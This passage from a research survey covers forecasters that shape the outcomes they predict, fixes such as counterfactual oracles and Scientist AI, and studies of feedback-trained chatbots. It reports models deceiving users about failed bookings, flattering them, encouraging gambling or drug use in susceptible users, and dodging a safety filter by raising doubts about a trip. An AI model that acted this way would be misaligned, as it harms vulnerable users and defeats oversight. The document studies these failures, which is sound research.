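Hudson lists several ways steering could arise even if nobody trains for it. A model might search among possible forecasts for the one with the best expected score. Economic competition could act as an outer optimisation loop. A model trained only on historical data might start to steer after release, when it can tell that its forecasts affect the outcome.

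John_Maxwell (2019), in *The Dualist Predict-O-Matic ($100 prize)*, doubted that a forecaster would make self-fulfilling prophecies by default. The forecaster, called the Predict-O-Matic, might appear in its own model of the world without being treated differently from anything else there. His follow-up, *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies Aren't Always About Self-Awareness*, describes how a machine with only a rough model of itself might still believe in "superpredictors", which could lead it to make self-fulfilling forecasts. For example, if it has learned that a certain source is always right, it may expect whatever that source announces, even if the source is the machine itself.

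### Scoring only the answers nobody reads

Armstrong and O'Rourke's *counterfactual oracle* earns a reward only when nobody reads its answer. After each answer, a random device occasionally triggers an erasure, which hides the answer from everyone. An automatic system then waits for the outcome and scores the answer. In all other cases, the oracle receives zero reward and shuts down before people read what it wrote. Its reward is

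- *I* × S(*F*, *o*),

where *I* is 1 after an erasure and 0 otherwise, *F* is the quantity in question, *o* is the answer, and S is a score that is highest on average when *o* is the expected value of *F*. An answer that manipulates its readers earns nothing, because the oracle is rewarded only if there are no readers. Its best answer is therefore the expected value of *F* in a world where nobody sees the forecast.

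Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network to forecast the profits of 26 imaginary companies. If an erasure hid the forecast, a company earned a fixed profit. Otherwise it earned 70% of that profit plus 60% of the forecast. A company that would have earned 6 with its forecast hidden therefore earned 7.8 if the network published a forecast of 6. The network's error fell to zero for hidden forecasts but not for published ones.

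The oracle thus predicts what would happen if nobody read its forecast, while people usually want to know what will happen. Suppose a panda-site user who sees no forecast becomes a fan with probability 0.3, but one who reads the oracle's forecast of 0.3 becomes a fan with probability 0.35. The forecast is then off by 0.05, and the error would be larger if people reacted more strongly. For warnings, though, it is often more useful to know what would happen if nobody read the forecast. Holtman notes that when we ask an oracle about future risks, we want its predictions to stop themselves from coming true. For example, a town needs to know how much damage a flood would do if nobody were warned.

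But the erasures have drawbacks. If the device hides one answer in a hundred, the oracle learns from only one question in a hundred. It can learn whether a treatment works only if doctors try the treatment when the answer has been erased. If they also ask a second oracle, the first will forecast a world in which people read the second one's answer. Holtman avoids real erasures by making them happen only in the altered world in which the agent plans, but this requires an accurate model of what people would do without the answer.

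Armstrong and O'Rourke also propose a *low-bandwidth oracle*, which can choose only from a short list of answers that its designers consider safe. This prevents it from writing a persuasive essay, but people always read its answer. Armstrong and O'Rourke warn against questions where naming a possibility is enough to make it likely. An example would be "Which of these songs will be the summer hit?"

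### Changing how forecasts are scored

A scoring rule is *strictly proper* if a forecaster gets its best expected score only by reporting what it believes. Squared error has this property when the forecast can't affect the outcome. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) notes that most work on such rules makes this assumption, which McCarthy stated explicitly in 1956.

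Oesterheld and colleagues prove that without the assumption, every strictly proper scoring rule rewards a dishonest forecast in some situations, even if there is exactly one honest forecast. In their simulations of 948 random situations with five possible outcomes each, the straight-line distance between the best-scoring forecast and the true probabilities averaged 0.10.

For questions with two possible answers, a different scoring rule can make the best-scoring forecast as close to honest as the designers like, provided they know a limit on the forecast's influence. It must make the penalty for misreporting large compared with the gain from shifting the outcome. Oesterheld and colleagues do this with a score that grows exponentially with the forecast probability. On the panda site, where each point added to the forecast moves the true probability by half a point, keeping the forecast within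 0.01 of the truth means their rule makes accuracy about 360 times more important at a probability of 2/3 than at 1/2. A system trained on this score may therefore be very inaccurate near 1/2. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that any rule with the same guarantee has a similar imbalance.

With three or more outcomes, no proper rule can make the error arbitrarily small for a given amount of influence. Even with two outcomes, the rule makes the forecaster prefer either the highest or the lowest honest forecast, so designers could build a rule that rewards an honest 10% forecast of a bank run more than an honest 90% one. But they would first have to know which outcome is harmful, and the forecaster would then have a stake in that outcome. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) also constructs a class of rules that discourages manipulation, in a model that includes audits.

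Another approach is to ask for a forecast *conditional* on each possible action, and let people use the forecasts to choose one. If forecasts affect the outcome only through that choice, a forecast can't change the outcome of the action it is conditional on. But the forecaster can influence which action people choose. Hudson illustrates this with an example from Othman and Sandholm, in which one action leads to a good outcome with probability 0.5 and another with probability 0.25. The forecaster's score is the logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened. If it is honest, people choose the better action and its expected score is −0.69. If it instead gives the better action a probability of only 0.2, people choose the other one, so the false forecast is never tested. The forecaster is scored only on its honest forecast for the action they took, and its expected score is −0.56.

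Hudson's solution is to have at least two forecasters compete. Each receives its own score minus the average score of the others, so the total is always zero. If people choose a more predictable action, every forecaster's score before subtraction rises equally, so none of them gains. Suppose one forecaster lies as before while a rival reports 50%, and people act on the more favourable forecast for each action. They choose the better action, and the liar's expected score before subtraction is −0.92, compared with −0.69 for the rival. Hudson proves that in every equilibrium people choose the action they prefer and the forecasts for that action are honest. Forecasts for the other actions may still be somewhat wrong. No other kind of symmetric scoring rule achieves this, so such honesty is unlikely to arise by accident.

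Hudson tested the idea in a simulation with eight actions and eight outcomes. Models trained separately made better predictions about the chosen actions, because they steered people towards predictable ones, but worse predictions about actions overall. The benefit to the people choosing stopped growing. With zero-sum training, accuracy and benefit continued to rise. This training also reduced manipulation in models that had already learned to manipulate.

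The proofs assume that all the forecasters know the true probabilities, which isn't true in the case of the trader with secret information. The list of actions must also be detailed enough. In Hudson's example, a professor asks which restaurant to visit but not which dish to order, and a forecast that he won't enjoy the meal may lead him to order something cheap.

A version of the same scoring works on the panda site. Suppose the site publishes the average of two forecasts and scores each forecaster by how far its squared error is below its rival's. If both say 0.4, neither gains by changing. A forecaster that drops to 0 lowers the published average to 0.2 and the true probability to 0.3. Its expected squared error is 0.30, while its rival's is 0.22. For the bank, however, 10% and 90% are both honest, and the newspaper can't use competition over accuracy to choose which to publish.

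### Scientist AI

The most ambitious plan for a forecaster without goals is Scientist AI, which the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and others proposed in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). Bengio's nonprofit, LawZero, is developing it. *The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), an overview of the plan, divides agency into affordances (the means to act), goal-directedness and intelligence, and proposes limiting the first two while increasing the third. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) gives a mathematical argument for its safety.

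The central component is a Predictor that estimates the probability that a statement is true. Before training, the designers convert most text into records of who claimed what. The Predictor can then learn from "this author wrote that the bank is safe" without treating the bank's safety as a fact, and it can explain people's goals without copying them. Its target is the Bayesian posterior, the probabilities that follow from its starting assumptions and a fixed dataset.

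Training also has to be *consequence-invariant*, meaning it never favours a version of the Predictor because of what its published answers bring about. This rules out rewarding the Predictor for real-world results. Engineers also can't choose between saved versions by their accuracy after release, because that would favour a version that makes people more predictable. They may still add later outcomes to the data for a new training run.

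The Predictor can still forecast the effects of its own answers. On the panda site, it would estimate the probability that the user becomes a fan *if the site publishes a forecast of q*. Its estimate would be 0.2 if the site publishes 0, and 0.4 if the site publishes 0.4. Separate code, which Bengio and colleagues call the scaffold, then looks for a forecast that equals the Predictor's estimate of the probability once that forecast is published, as 0.4 does here. If several forecasts qualify, the scaffold chooses between them by explicit criteria that people can audit. If none do, it looks for the closest match.

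This is an improvement over a forecaster that makes the choice through a hidden preference for predictable people. For the bank, programmers could set the scaffold to publish the honest forecast with the lowest chance of a run. But for the teenager and the political channel, they would have to rank the teenager's possible tastes, which indifferent designs were supposed to make unnecessary.

The safety argument concerns Predictors that would cause serious harm even though a guardrail withholds answers it judges too risky. Bengio and colleagues bound the probability that training produces such a Predictor by

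- C × R,

where R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors at any level of training error, before training favours some over others, and C is the most that training can multiply this share. For example, if R were one in a billion and C were a thousand, the probability would be at most one in a million. They argue that R is small because a dangerous Predictor would have to underestimate harm in a coordinated way across many questions. They expect C to be small because training contains no signal that rewards harmful consequences.

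The formula follows from the definitions, so the dispute is about whether C and R are small. A network that predicts people well has to model how they plan and deceive, so a critic could argue that mechanisms for pursuing goals are common among accurate Predictors, even if they are rare among random ones. Bengio and colleagues reply that a hidden planner would still need a coordinated pattern of errors to do harm, and that training penalises errors. They concede that the Predictor might hold beliefs it can't express in words, which their method would not reveal.

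The argument also depends on parts that don't exist yet. The paper states requirements for converting text into records of claims but gives no complete algorithm. It assumes that training brings the Predictor close to the Bayesian posterior, and that the data and starting assumptions don't favour harmful outcomes. Even LawZero's press release, *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), describes the result as a formal case that rests on assumptions, not an absolute guarantee.

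The bound largely excludes changes in preferences. It covers harms that require the Predictor to deviate from honest forecasts, but an honest forecast can also shift a user's tastes. The guardrail would block such a forecast only if the designers had listed that shift as a harm and the Predictor judged it likely enough. The bound also excludes deliberate misuse, honest mistakes and groups of interacting Predictors.

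Supporters of goal-free prediction sometimes remove the problem by definition. *Using predictors in corrigible systems* argues that an ideal predictor has no goals beyond its next prediction. It acknowledges that this idealisation excludes a predictor that chooses among equally valid self-fulfilling forecasts for some further purpose. But people who deploy a real predictor still need some way to choose among those forecasts.

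Other critics doubt the approach will matter in practice. According to the podcast host Rob Wiblin, they argue that it would be less technically solid than it looks on paper, and that it may arrive too late because leading AI systems are advancing quickly and are expensive to match. *AI Safety* (2026) is more favourable, but treats Scientist AI as one component that still needs independent verification and operational controls.

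Wiblin reports that until recently the biggest practical objection was that people want agents. Bengio now believes that the same Predictor can be the basis of a capable agent without losing its safety guarantees, but the published bound doesn't cover such agents. A scaffold that chooses actions by their forecast consequences is designed to weigh some of those consequences, and its programmers have to decide whether to include changes in people's preferences.

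## What training on user feedback does to language models

Companies train chatbots to win people's approval. A large language model first learns to predict text. Its developers then collect scores for its replies and adjust the model to make high-scoring replies more likely. Many scores come from paid annotators or other models, but some come from users pressing a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button. Users may press thumbs-up because a reply was useful, because it was flattering, or because it changed what they believe or want. The rating is the same in each case, so training can reward all of these replies.

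There is good evidence that language models can predict users' reactions and change users' minds. Neither ability shows that training has made a model seek such changes, which is what indifferent designs are supposed to prevent.

### A forecast with an adjustable weight

Meta's chatbot lets users mark a reply with a heart. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a model on a million replies to predict which ones would receive a heart. Before using the model's predictions to train the chatbot, they compared ten versions of it, none of which they had trained directly to earn hearts. The average prediction for each version had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in hearts when real users tried it.

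Next, they added the forecast to a reward that already counted helpfulness and safety, and trained three otherwise identical versions:

| Weight on the heart forecast | Change in hearts from users | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none (baseline) | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | 2.8% |

Users give a heart to about one reply in a thousand, so the 28% increase means about 28 extra hearts per 100,000 replies. The same training lowered helpfulness scores by 4% at the lower weight and 16% at the higher one. Users often leave a heart as they end a conversation, and replies containing "bye" had been twice as likely as average to get one. The version with the highest weight sometimes ended conversations for no reason and repeatedly said goodbye to a user who was typing gibberish.

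The experiment doesn't show that the chatbot changed anyone's preferences, because Han and colleagues counted heart reactions and did not examine the users. The forecast also covered one reply at a time, so training did not reward the chatbot for making users fonder of it in later conversations. But Han and colleagues recommend using the forecast to decide which versions to release, which would create an outer loop of selection around training. They also suggest user retention as a future signal.

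### Changing minds on request

The best evidence that language models can change people's minds comes from experiments that randomly assigned people to different conversations. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four such experiments with 6,923 people. In the first, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI, and then rated their agreement again. A control group chatted with an AI about something non-political.

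Some of the human persuaders were elite debaters, including four world champions, who had helped choose the proposals and been paid to research them. They moved people 8.3 points towards the proposal compared with the control group. The AI moved people 4.6 points further. Its advantage seems to have come from the amount of information it supplied, since its messages averaged 294 words and the debaters' averaged 54. When the researchers limited its messages to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. The number of factual claims in a conversation predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims.

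Most of the effect wore off. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues questioned 2,782 participants again, five to ten months after their conversations. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero. In another experiment, the AI persuaded people to give more of a £1 bonus to charity than professional fundraisers did, but about four and a half months later neither had a detectable effect on a new donation. The researchers preregistered the main experiments but not this follow-up.

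These results give some support to Farquhar and colleagues' hypothesis that political beliefs are stable. If most of the effect of deliberate persuasion fades within a year, accidental influence from a single conversation should fade too. But people talk to chatbots many times, and nobody knows yet whether repeated conversations sustain the effect or add to it.

The models in these experiments tried to persuade because they were instructed to. The results show what the models can do when asked, but not whether they would try to persuade without being asked. Researchers have to train a model on approval to find out what effect that training has.

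### Simulated users who reward bad advice

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, did this with simulated users. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model whose safety training made it behave well in nearly all their tests, and trained it separately in four settings:

| Setting | What the simulated user rewards | What the model learned to do |
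|---|---|---|
| Therapy | support for a harmful habit, such as gambling | encourage the habit |
| Booking a ticket, when the booking tool fails | not hearing about the error | claim success, or talk the user out of booking |
| Advice on trying something risky | the good experience that follows if they try it | leave out the risks |
| Political questions | agreement | agree with even extreme views |

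The training repeated a short cycle:

1. The model replies to users in situations that another language model has written, about 128,000 in all.
2. A language model playing the user rates each reply from 1 to 10.
3. The top sixteenth of conversations count as thumbs-up, and the bottom sixteenth as thumbs-down.
4. A training method called Kahneman-Tversky Optimization makes replies like the first group more likely and replies like the second less likely.

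Harmful behaviour emerged within a few cycles, even though the model could discover it only through random variation in its replies. Larger Gemma 2 models, which belong to another family, developed it too. The conversations lasted only one or two exchanges, so a short planning horizon did not prevent the behaviour.

In the booking and advice settings, the rating depends on how the reply changes the user. A false report makes the user believe that they have a ticket, and encouragement makes them more likely to try online bingo. The objective therefore allows an instrumental control incentive on that belief or decision. In the therapy setting, the user already wants permission to gamble and rewards the model for giving it. The reply may strengthen the habit, but the rating would be just as high if it didn't. Removing the incentive to change users would therefore do little to reduce this kind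 of *sycophancy* (telling people what they want to hear).

### Two users in a hundred

Williams and colleagues divided the therapy users into two groups, because not everyone who asks for help with gambling wants encouragement to gamble. Susceptible users rewarded encouragement, while the others rewarded sound advice. The model received notes about each user, which described the susceptible ones as gullible or dependent. Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the model learned to encourage them and give the others sound advice.

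A small calculation shows why such a small group matters. Suppose that susceptible users rate encouragement 9 and sound advice 4, while the others rate encouragement 3 and sound advice 7:

| Policy | Rating from the 2% | Rating from the 98% | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encourage everyone | 9 | 3 | 3.12 |
| Give everyone sound advice | 4 | 7 | 6.94 |
| Encourage only the susceptible | 9 | 7 | 7.04 |

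A model that couldn't tell users apart would do best by giving sound advice, but one that can gains another 0.1 by treating the susceptible users badly. A company that looked only at the average would see a slight improvement.

The model learned to target susceptible users even when the notes didn't describe them as gullible. In a follow-up experiment, the notes differed only in the user's favourite colour, which was red for susceptible users and blue for the others. The model learned to exploit the susceptible users even faster, perhaps because the word "gullible" had made it behave more cautiously. When the opening messages and notes were identical for both groups, the model could only tell them apart during the conversation. It then behaved harmfully with 75% of the susceptible users and 20% of the others.

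### What the filters missed

Williams and colleagues first tried to prevent the harm by adding examples from two existing safety datasets to the training data. This had little effect on how the model behaved with its simulated users, even when the examples made up as much as 75% of the data. It did improve the model's scores on standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language. But those tests had barely detected the problem before the examples were added, and they detected nothing in the model trained with simulated users of whom 2% were susceptible.

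They also used GPT-4o-mini to remove harmful conversations before the model could learn from them. They tried four versions of this filter, and none worked best in every setting. In the therapy and political settings, the filter detected most harmful conversations, yet the model still learned to be harmful from borderline ones that passed the filter.

In the booking setting, the filter's input showed that the booking had failed, and its instructions listed hiding errors as an example of deception, so it stopped the model from learning to claim success. The model instead learned to raise doubts about the trip itself, for example by asking whether the user really wanted to visit New York in such weather. The user still did not hear about the error, so the rating stayed high. The argument for indifference predicts this kind of substitution. An objective that gave no credit for the user's change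 of mind would remove the reward for both tricks, but Williams and colleagues did not test one.

Their simulations exaggerate some of the incentives. The booking tool always failed, and users who tried something risky always enjoyed it. The researchers say they wanted to show that such behaviour can emerge in plausible settings, not to estimate how often it does.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

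A few months later, GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, became sycophantic after OpenAI added user ratings to its training. OpenAI released the update on 24 and 25 April 2025, when ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, including changes to how the model used memory and more recent data. Another added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy under control. It says the user ratings probably made the problem worse because they sometimes favour agreeable replies.

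Before release, the updated model did well on fixed sets of questions. Users also seemed to like it in an A/B test, which compares versions on separate groups of users. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but no test measured sycophancy, and OpenAI decided to trust the users' response. The A/B test had the same weakness as the new training signal, because both measured whether people liked the replies.

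Two days after the release, the company changed the model's instructions to limit the damage. The next day, it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It promised to add tests for sycophancy, to give more weight to testers' impressions, and to block releases over problems such as deception even when user tests look good.

In its first, shorter account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. This should help with flattery that people soon tire of, but a user who has come to depend on a chatbot for reassurance might also report great satisfaction six months later. OpenAI's accounts contain no evidence that GPT-4o's replies were aimed at making users dependent, since agreeable replies can also please people without changing them.

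### Approval in real conversations

Ratings from real users can favour harmful replies too. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used automated tools to search 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude for replies that could distort a user's beliefs, replace the user's own value judgements, or lead the user to act against their values. Severe cases were rare. The most common, a severe risk of distorted beliefs, occurred in fewer than one conversation in a thousand.

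In a separate set of user-rated conversations, those with a moderate or severe risk received a thumbs-up more often than average. The researchers also tested a preference model, which predicts which of two replies people would prefer and can supply the reward in training. It did not reliably discourage risky replies, even though its developers had trained it to favour helpful, honest and harmless ones.

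Real ratings therefore seem to contain an incentive, at least in these conversations. But the reason users approved is not clear from the ratings. People who like to defer to a chatbot may just give higher ratings in general. The share of rated conversations that were risky also rose between late 2024 and late 2025, but Sharma and colleagues do not attribute this to any particular model. The mix of people who leave ratings may have changed, or users may have come to trust the chatbot more.

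The data include some apparent changes in users' beliefs and behaviour outside the chat. Some users adopted and acted on conspiracy theories that the chatbot had endorsed. Others sent personal messages that the chatbot had written and later regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". Without a comparison group, we can't tell how many of these people would have done something similar anyway.

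### How to tell whether a model seeks the change

Suppose a chatbot trained in the advice setting tells users about the fun of online bingo and omits the risk of addiction. It may have learned to get people to play, or it may just have learned that cheerful replies score well. Both explanations fit the transcripts, and comparing the chatbot with the model before training wouldn't show which is right, because training caused the behaviour either way.

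A better comparison would use two training runs that differ only in whether the user's decision affects the rating. If the model omits the risks only in the run where the decision affects the rating, training has rewarded it for changing the decision. The model would then be pursuing an incentive to influence the user, in Krueger and colleagues' terms.

Researchers could use Ward and colleagues' behavioural test to find out whether the finished model itself aims at the user's decision. They would guarantee the outcome, for example by having the user mention that they have already paid for tonight's game and will certainly play. A model that omitted the risks to get them to play would no longer have that reason, while a merely cheerful one would still omit them. Researchers could also block one method of persuasion and see whether the same model finds another without further training. The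 booking experiment doesn't quite test this, because Williams and colleagues trained a separate model with the filter. Their result shows that training finds another method when one is blocked, but not that an already trained model would.

A model's own account of its reasons is weaker evidence. Williams and colleagues asked a therapy model to write out its reasoning before each reply. With a susceptible user who had been off methamphetamine for three days, it planned to recommend a small dose, partly "to keep him coming back to therapy". This looks like a plan to influence him, but the model usually described harmful advice as good for the user, and written reasoning may not reflect how a model chooses its replies. The researchers had also used an extreme prompt that told the model to keep questioning its motives.

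### When a model's aims differ from its objective

The theorems behind indifferent designs apply only to policies that are optimal for a given score, but training produces a policy that did well on its training examples. Many policies may do equally well on those examples yet behave differently elsewhere.

For example, designers might train a health chatbot on a score that gives no credit for changing users' opinions. One possible model gives the most accurate answer, and another gives the answer most likely to win the user's trust. If every user in training trusts accurate answers most, the two models give the same replies and get the same scores, so training could produce the second model even though the score doesn't reward winning trust. After release, that model would begin to agree with a user's fear of vaccines if the user trusted only people who share it.

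Researchers call this *goal misgeneralisation*: a model remains competent in a new situation but pursues a goal that only happened to match the intended one during training. This behaviour doesn't contradict the theorems, because a model that gives worse answers after release is not optimal for its score in those conversations.

In her talk *Implications of Human Model Misspecification for Alignment*, about her work at Google DeepMind, Dragan (2024) describes one way a model might acquire such a goal. To predict what people will write or do next, a language model may have to learn how people plan to get what they want. Later training needs only to direct this ability towards some goal that produces good behaviour in training, and that goal may be one nobody intended. Dragan expects that a capable model would know people disapprove of what it is doing, but training does not optimise that knowledge.

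Her argument exposes a limitation of indifference. Training with an indifferent score doesn't reward a model for influencing people, but it also doesn't discourage any existing tendency to do so, unless that tendency lowers the scores of its replies. Language models may well start with such tendencies, since they learn from text full of advertising, flattery and political argument. A penalty on preference change would discourage these tendencies, but it has a drawback that the next section considers.

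Dragan offers an argument without data, but the experiments by Williams and colleagues show how far learned behaviour can spread. A model trained only in the advice setting also lied consistently about failed bookings. If designers removed the incentive to deceive from the booking task alone, the model might still learn to deceive from its other training. In the colour experiment, the model learned to treat a love of red as a sign of susceptibility, so after release it might also encourage a gambler who likes red but wants honest advice.

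More recent evidence suggests that not every pattern in a model's behaviour reflects a goal. When researchers ask language models to choose between pairs of outcomes, the models' choices show consistent preferences, including some that nobody intended, such as valuing people of some nationalities above others. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether such preferences motivate models in realistic tasks. In one test, they offered models outcomes that the models had ranked highly in return for better work. They concluded that consistent choices are not evidence that the preferences affect behaviour elsewhere. A chatbot that says it would like its users to be more trusting may therefore do nothing to increase their trust.

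### An experiment that seems to be missing

The obvious next step is to train a large language model on user approval with the channel of influence removed and see whether the manipulation disappears. Nobody seems to have published such an experiment, although a short search of preprints could easily have missed one. *MONA* comes closest, since it trained a language model without credit for later steps, but its tasks did not involve users' preferences. Williams and colleagues doubt that any existing proposal would be enough without unrealistic assumptions.

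Their advice setting would suit such a test because it includes a program that estimates how likely each reply is to make the user take the risk. For example, an encouraging reply might lead the user to play bingo with probability 0.8, and a balanced reply with probability 0.3. If users who play rate the conversation 9 and the others rate it 5, the encouraging reply has an expected rating of 0.8 × 9 + 0.2 × 5 = 8.2, and the balanced reply has one of 0.3 × 9 + 0.7 × 5 = 6.2.

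A path-specific objective would score both replies using 0.3, the probability that a user plays after a balanced reply. Both would then score 6.2, and the model would gain nothing by getting people to play. But if users also rate the encouraging reply half a point higher because they enjoy its tone, it scores 6.7. The model still chooses it, and 80% of users still play.

The experimenters would therefore have to measure what happens to the users as well as how the model's incentives change. They could then test the trained model in the booking setting, without further training, to see whether it tells users that their booking has failed.

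## Whether an agent should give weight to the changes it foresees

Ignoring a foreseen change can be bad for both users and the company. Suppose a news app shows a user five headlines in a row. While the user trusts the app, they click a clickbait headline with probability 0.6 and an honest one with probability 0.5. A single clickbait headline destroys this trust, after which they click any headline with probability 0.2. Five clickbait headlines therefore bring 0.6 + 4 × 0.2 = 1.4 clicks on average, while five honest ones bring 2.5. An indifferent app forecasts the loss of trust but gives it no weight. It scores all five headlines by the user's original trust, which gives 3.0 for clickbait and 2.5 for honest headlines, so it shows clickbait.

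The example adapts one from the 2024 paper by Carroll and colleagues, in which a system also chooses clickbait if it judges by the user's initial preferences or by those the user would have had without the system. Critics of indifference conclude that an agent should forecast a change in preferences, judge whether it is harmful, and count any harm against the plan.

The argument for giving weight to foreseen changes has four premises. Any system that deals with people will change them, whether or not it aims to. A foreseen harm is a reason against an action, as it is in the law on recklessness. Designers can state a good enough standard for telling good changes from bad ones. And an agent optimised against that standard will not exploit its mistakes. Defenders of indifference can accept the first two premises, but they doubt that anyone can write the standard, or that it would remain reliable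 under strong optimisation.

### Forecasting a recommender's effects before release

Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, propose forecasting how a new recommender would change people before it reaches any users. Their method learns from logs of the lists that earlier recommenders showed and the items that users picked:

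1. A neural network reads a user's history and estimates the user's current preferences.
2. The logs don't record preferences, so a fixed rule turns the estimate into a prediction of the user's next choice. Under this rule, people usually pick what they like, with some randomness. Training adjusts the network until its predictions match the recorded choices.
3. To test a new recommender, the network estimates a user's preferences, the recommender supplies a list, and the rule simulates a choice.
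4. The simulated choice becomes part of the user's history, and the cycle repeats. Many such runs show how preferences would drift under the new recommender.

The forecast doesn't show whether a change in preferences is harmful. The researchers name a few *safe shifts* that they trust and penalise a recommender for moving users away from them, so they don't have to define harm directly. One safe shift is no change. Another is the change that would occur if users saw random items. Ideally, they would use the way a user's tastes would develop if the user knew about all the available content, but nobody can collect that data.

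Let V(*u*) be the total value that the items a user picks would have for someone with preferences *u*. The distance from a safe shift is

- D = E[V(*u* actual)] − E[V(*u* safe)].

For example, if a new panda fan values five panda posts at 1 each, and their original self would have valued them at 0.4 each, the distance from the original preferences is 5 − 2 = 3. The main experiments gave equal weight to the actual preferences and both safe shifts, so the objective was

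- V(actual) + V(initial) + V(random).

This is three times the actual value minus D for each safe shift. The penalty therefore gives equal weight to the user as they are, as they were, and as they would have been with a random recommender.

Carroll and his co-authors tested the method on simulated users whose true preferences they could read. Some preferences made the users' behaviour more predictable, so a recommender could gain by shifting users towards those preferences. The table gives average totals over 1,000 runs. "Long-horizon" recommenders optimised the whole session, unlike the myopic ones.

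| Recommender | Value to actual user | By initial preferences | By random-recommender preferences | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic, no penalty | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Long-horizon, no penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Myopic, with penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
| Long-horizon, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

Without the penalty, the long-horizon recommender was the most engaging, but its users gained nothing from the items they picked, judged by their initial preferences. The penalty kept users much closer to both safe shifts. It also reduced the long-horizon recommender's engagement by about 30%, which the paper describes as slight, though a company might disagree.

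These recommenders trained on the simulated users themselves. A real company would have to use the learned model both to train a recommender and to evaluate it. When the researchers did this, the penalised long-horizon recommender had a true sum of 15.52 and the unpenalised one 3.36. The learned model's estimates, 15.15 and 7.17, ranked the two correctly. But the estimate for the unpenalised recommender, which changed users the most, was more than twice the true sum, perhaps because that recommender led users to preferences that were rare in the logs.

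Training against the learned model did not inflate the penalised recommender's estimate, but the recommender could choose from only six kinds of list, so it had little chance to find the model's errors. The researchers also designed the simulation so that long-horizon training would lead to manipulation, and they caution that real users' preferences change in more complex ways.

### Why the penalty can resist change

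Two of the three votes use initial preferences or those of a default, as the scores of indifferent designs do. The difference is that the indifferent recommender predicts what a user with the original preferences would choose, while the penalised recommender takes the choices of the real user, whose tastes may have changed, and values them by the original preferences. The penalised recommender's lists can therefore still affect its score by changing the user's tastes, so it can have an instrumental control incentive on those tastes.

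The vote for the original preferences can therefore make the recommender act like the earlier agent that keeps opinions fixed. If a user initially values each cat post at 2 and each panda post at 1, and a friend wins them over to pandas, each post they choose is then worth 1 instead of 2 by their original preferences, so the recommender gains by preventing the change. The 2022 paper acknowledges that a system optimised only for closeness to initial preferences would try to keep users as they are. Adding the other two votes weakens this pressure but doesn't necessarily remove it.

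### A reward function that changes with the person

A Markov decision process is the standard model of an agent that acts over many steps, and it uses a single fixed reward function. In 2024, Carroll and colleagues extended it to people whose preferences change. Their *dynamic-reward Markov decision process* consists of

- a set of states *s* of the world;
- a set of cognitive states *θ*, which cover whatever affects a person's judgements, including preferences, beliefs and moods;
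- a set of actions *a*;
- the probabilities T(*s*′, *θ*′ | *s*, *θ*, *a*) of the next world state and the next cognitive state;
- a reward function R_*θ*(*s*, *a*, *s*′) for each cognitive state.

An action can therefore change both the world and the standard by which the person judges it. The definition doesn't specify which *θ* to use when evaluating each step. A problem is *normatively ambiguous* if no policy is best under every reward function that the person could come to have.

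Bob's case, mentioned earlier, is ambiguous in this sense. Showing him conspiracy content turns him into a conspiracy theorist by the next step, and doing nothing returns him to his natural state. He values the system's actions as follows:

| Action | Bob in his natural state | Bob as a conspiracy theorist |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 10 | −100 |
| Show conspiracy content | −100 | 100 |

Over three steps that begin in his natural state, the choice of judge determines what the system does:

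| Who judges each step | Do nothing | Show content every time |
|---|---|---|
| Bob as he is at that step | 30 | −100 + 100 + 100 = 100 |
| Bob as he is at the end | 30 | 300 |
| Bob as he was at the start | 30 | −300 |
| Bob as he would have been without the system | 30 | −300 |

A system that judges each step by the preferences Bob holds at that step, as recommenders that maximise long-run clicks roughly do, can have an incentive to convert him. With only two steps, converting him would score 0 and doing nothing 20, so the incentive appears only when the system looks further ahead. For a simple class of problems, the paper proves that if a permanent change of preferences raises the average reward per step, a long enough horizon always creates an incentive to cause that change.

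Judging by final preferences is worse. Even over a single step, converting Bob scores 100 and doing nothing scores 10, because the new Bob approves of the conversion. The paper compares this objective to training chatbots on ratings people give after reading the replies.

The other four objectives are as follows. One counts only the current step. Another judges everything by a single reward function that the designers privilege, so its results depend on which one they pick. A third is the strict rule, described earlier, that allows no influence on preferences. The last is the researchers' own proposal, *ParetoUD*. It accepts a policy π only if it is *unambiguously desirable*, meaning that

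- E[total R_*θ* under π] ≥ E[total R_*θ* under doing nothing], for every *θ* the person could reach.

Among the policies that pass, it picks one that no other passing policy beats for some *θ* without doing worse for another. The next table gives the paper's results for Bob, the reluctant poet, clickbait (with at most two items) and Diana, who is tired and whose AI trainer can nudge her to exercise. Honest news counts as doing nothing.

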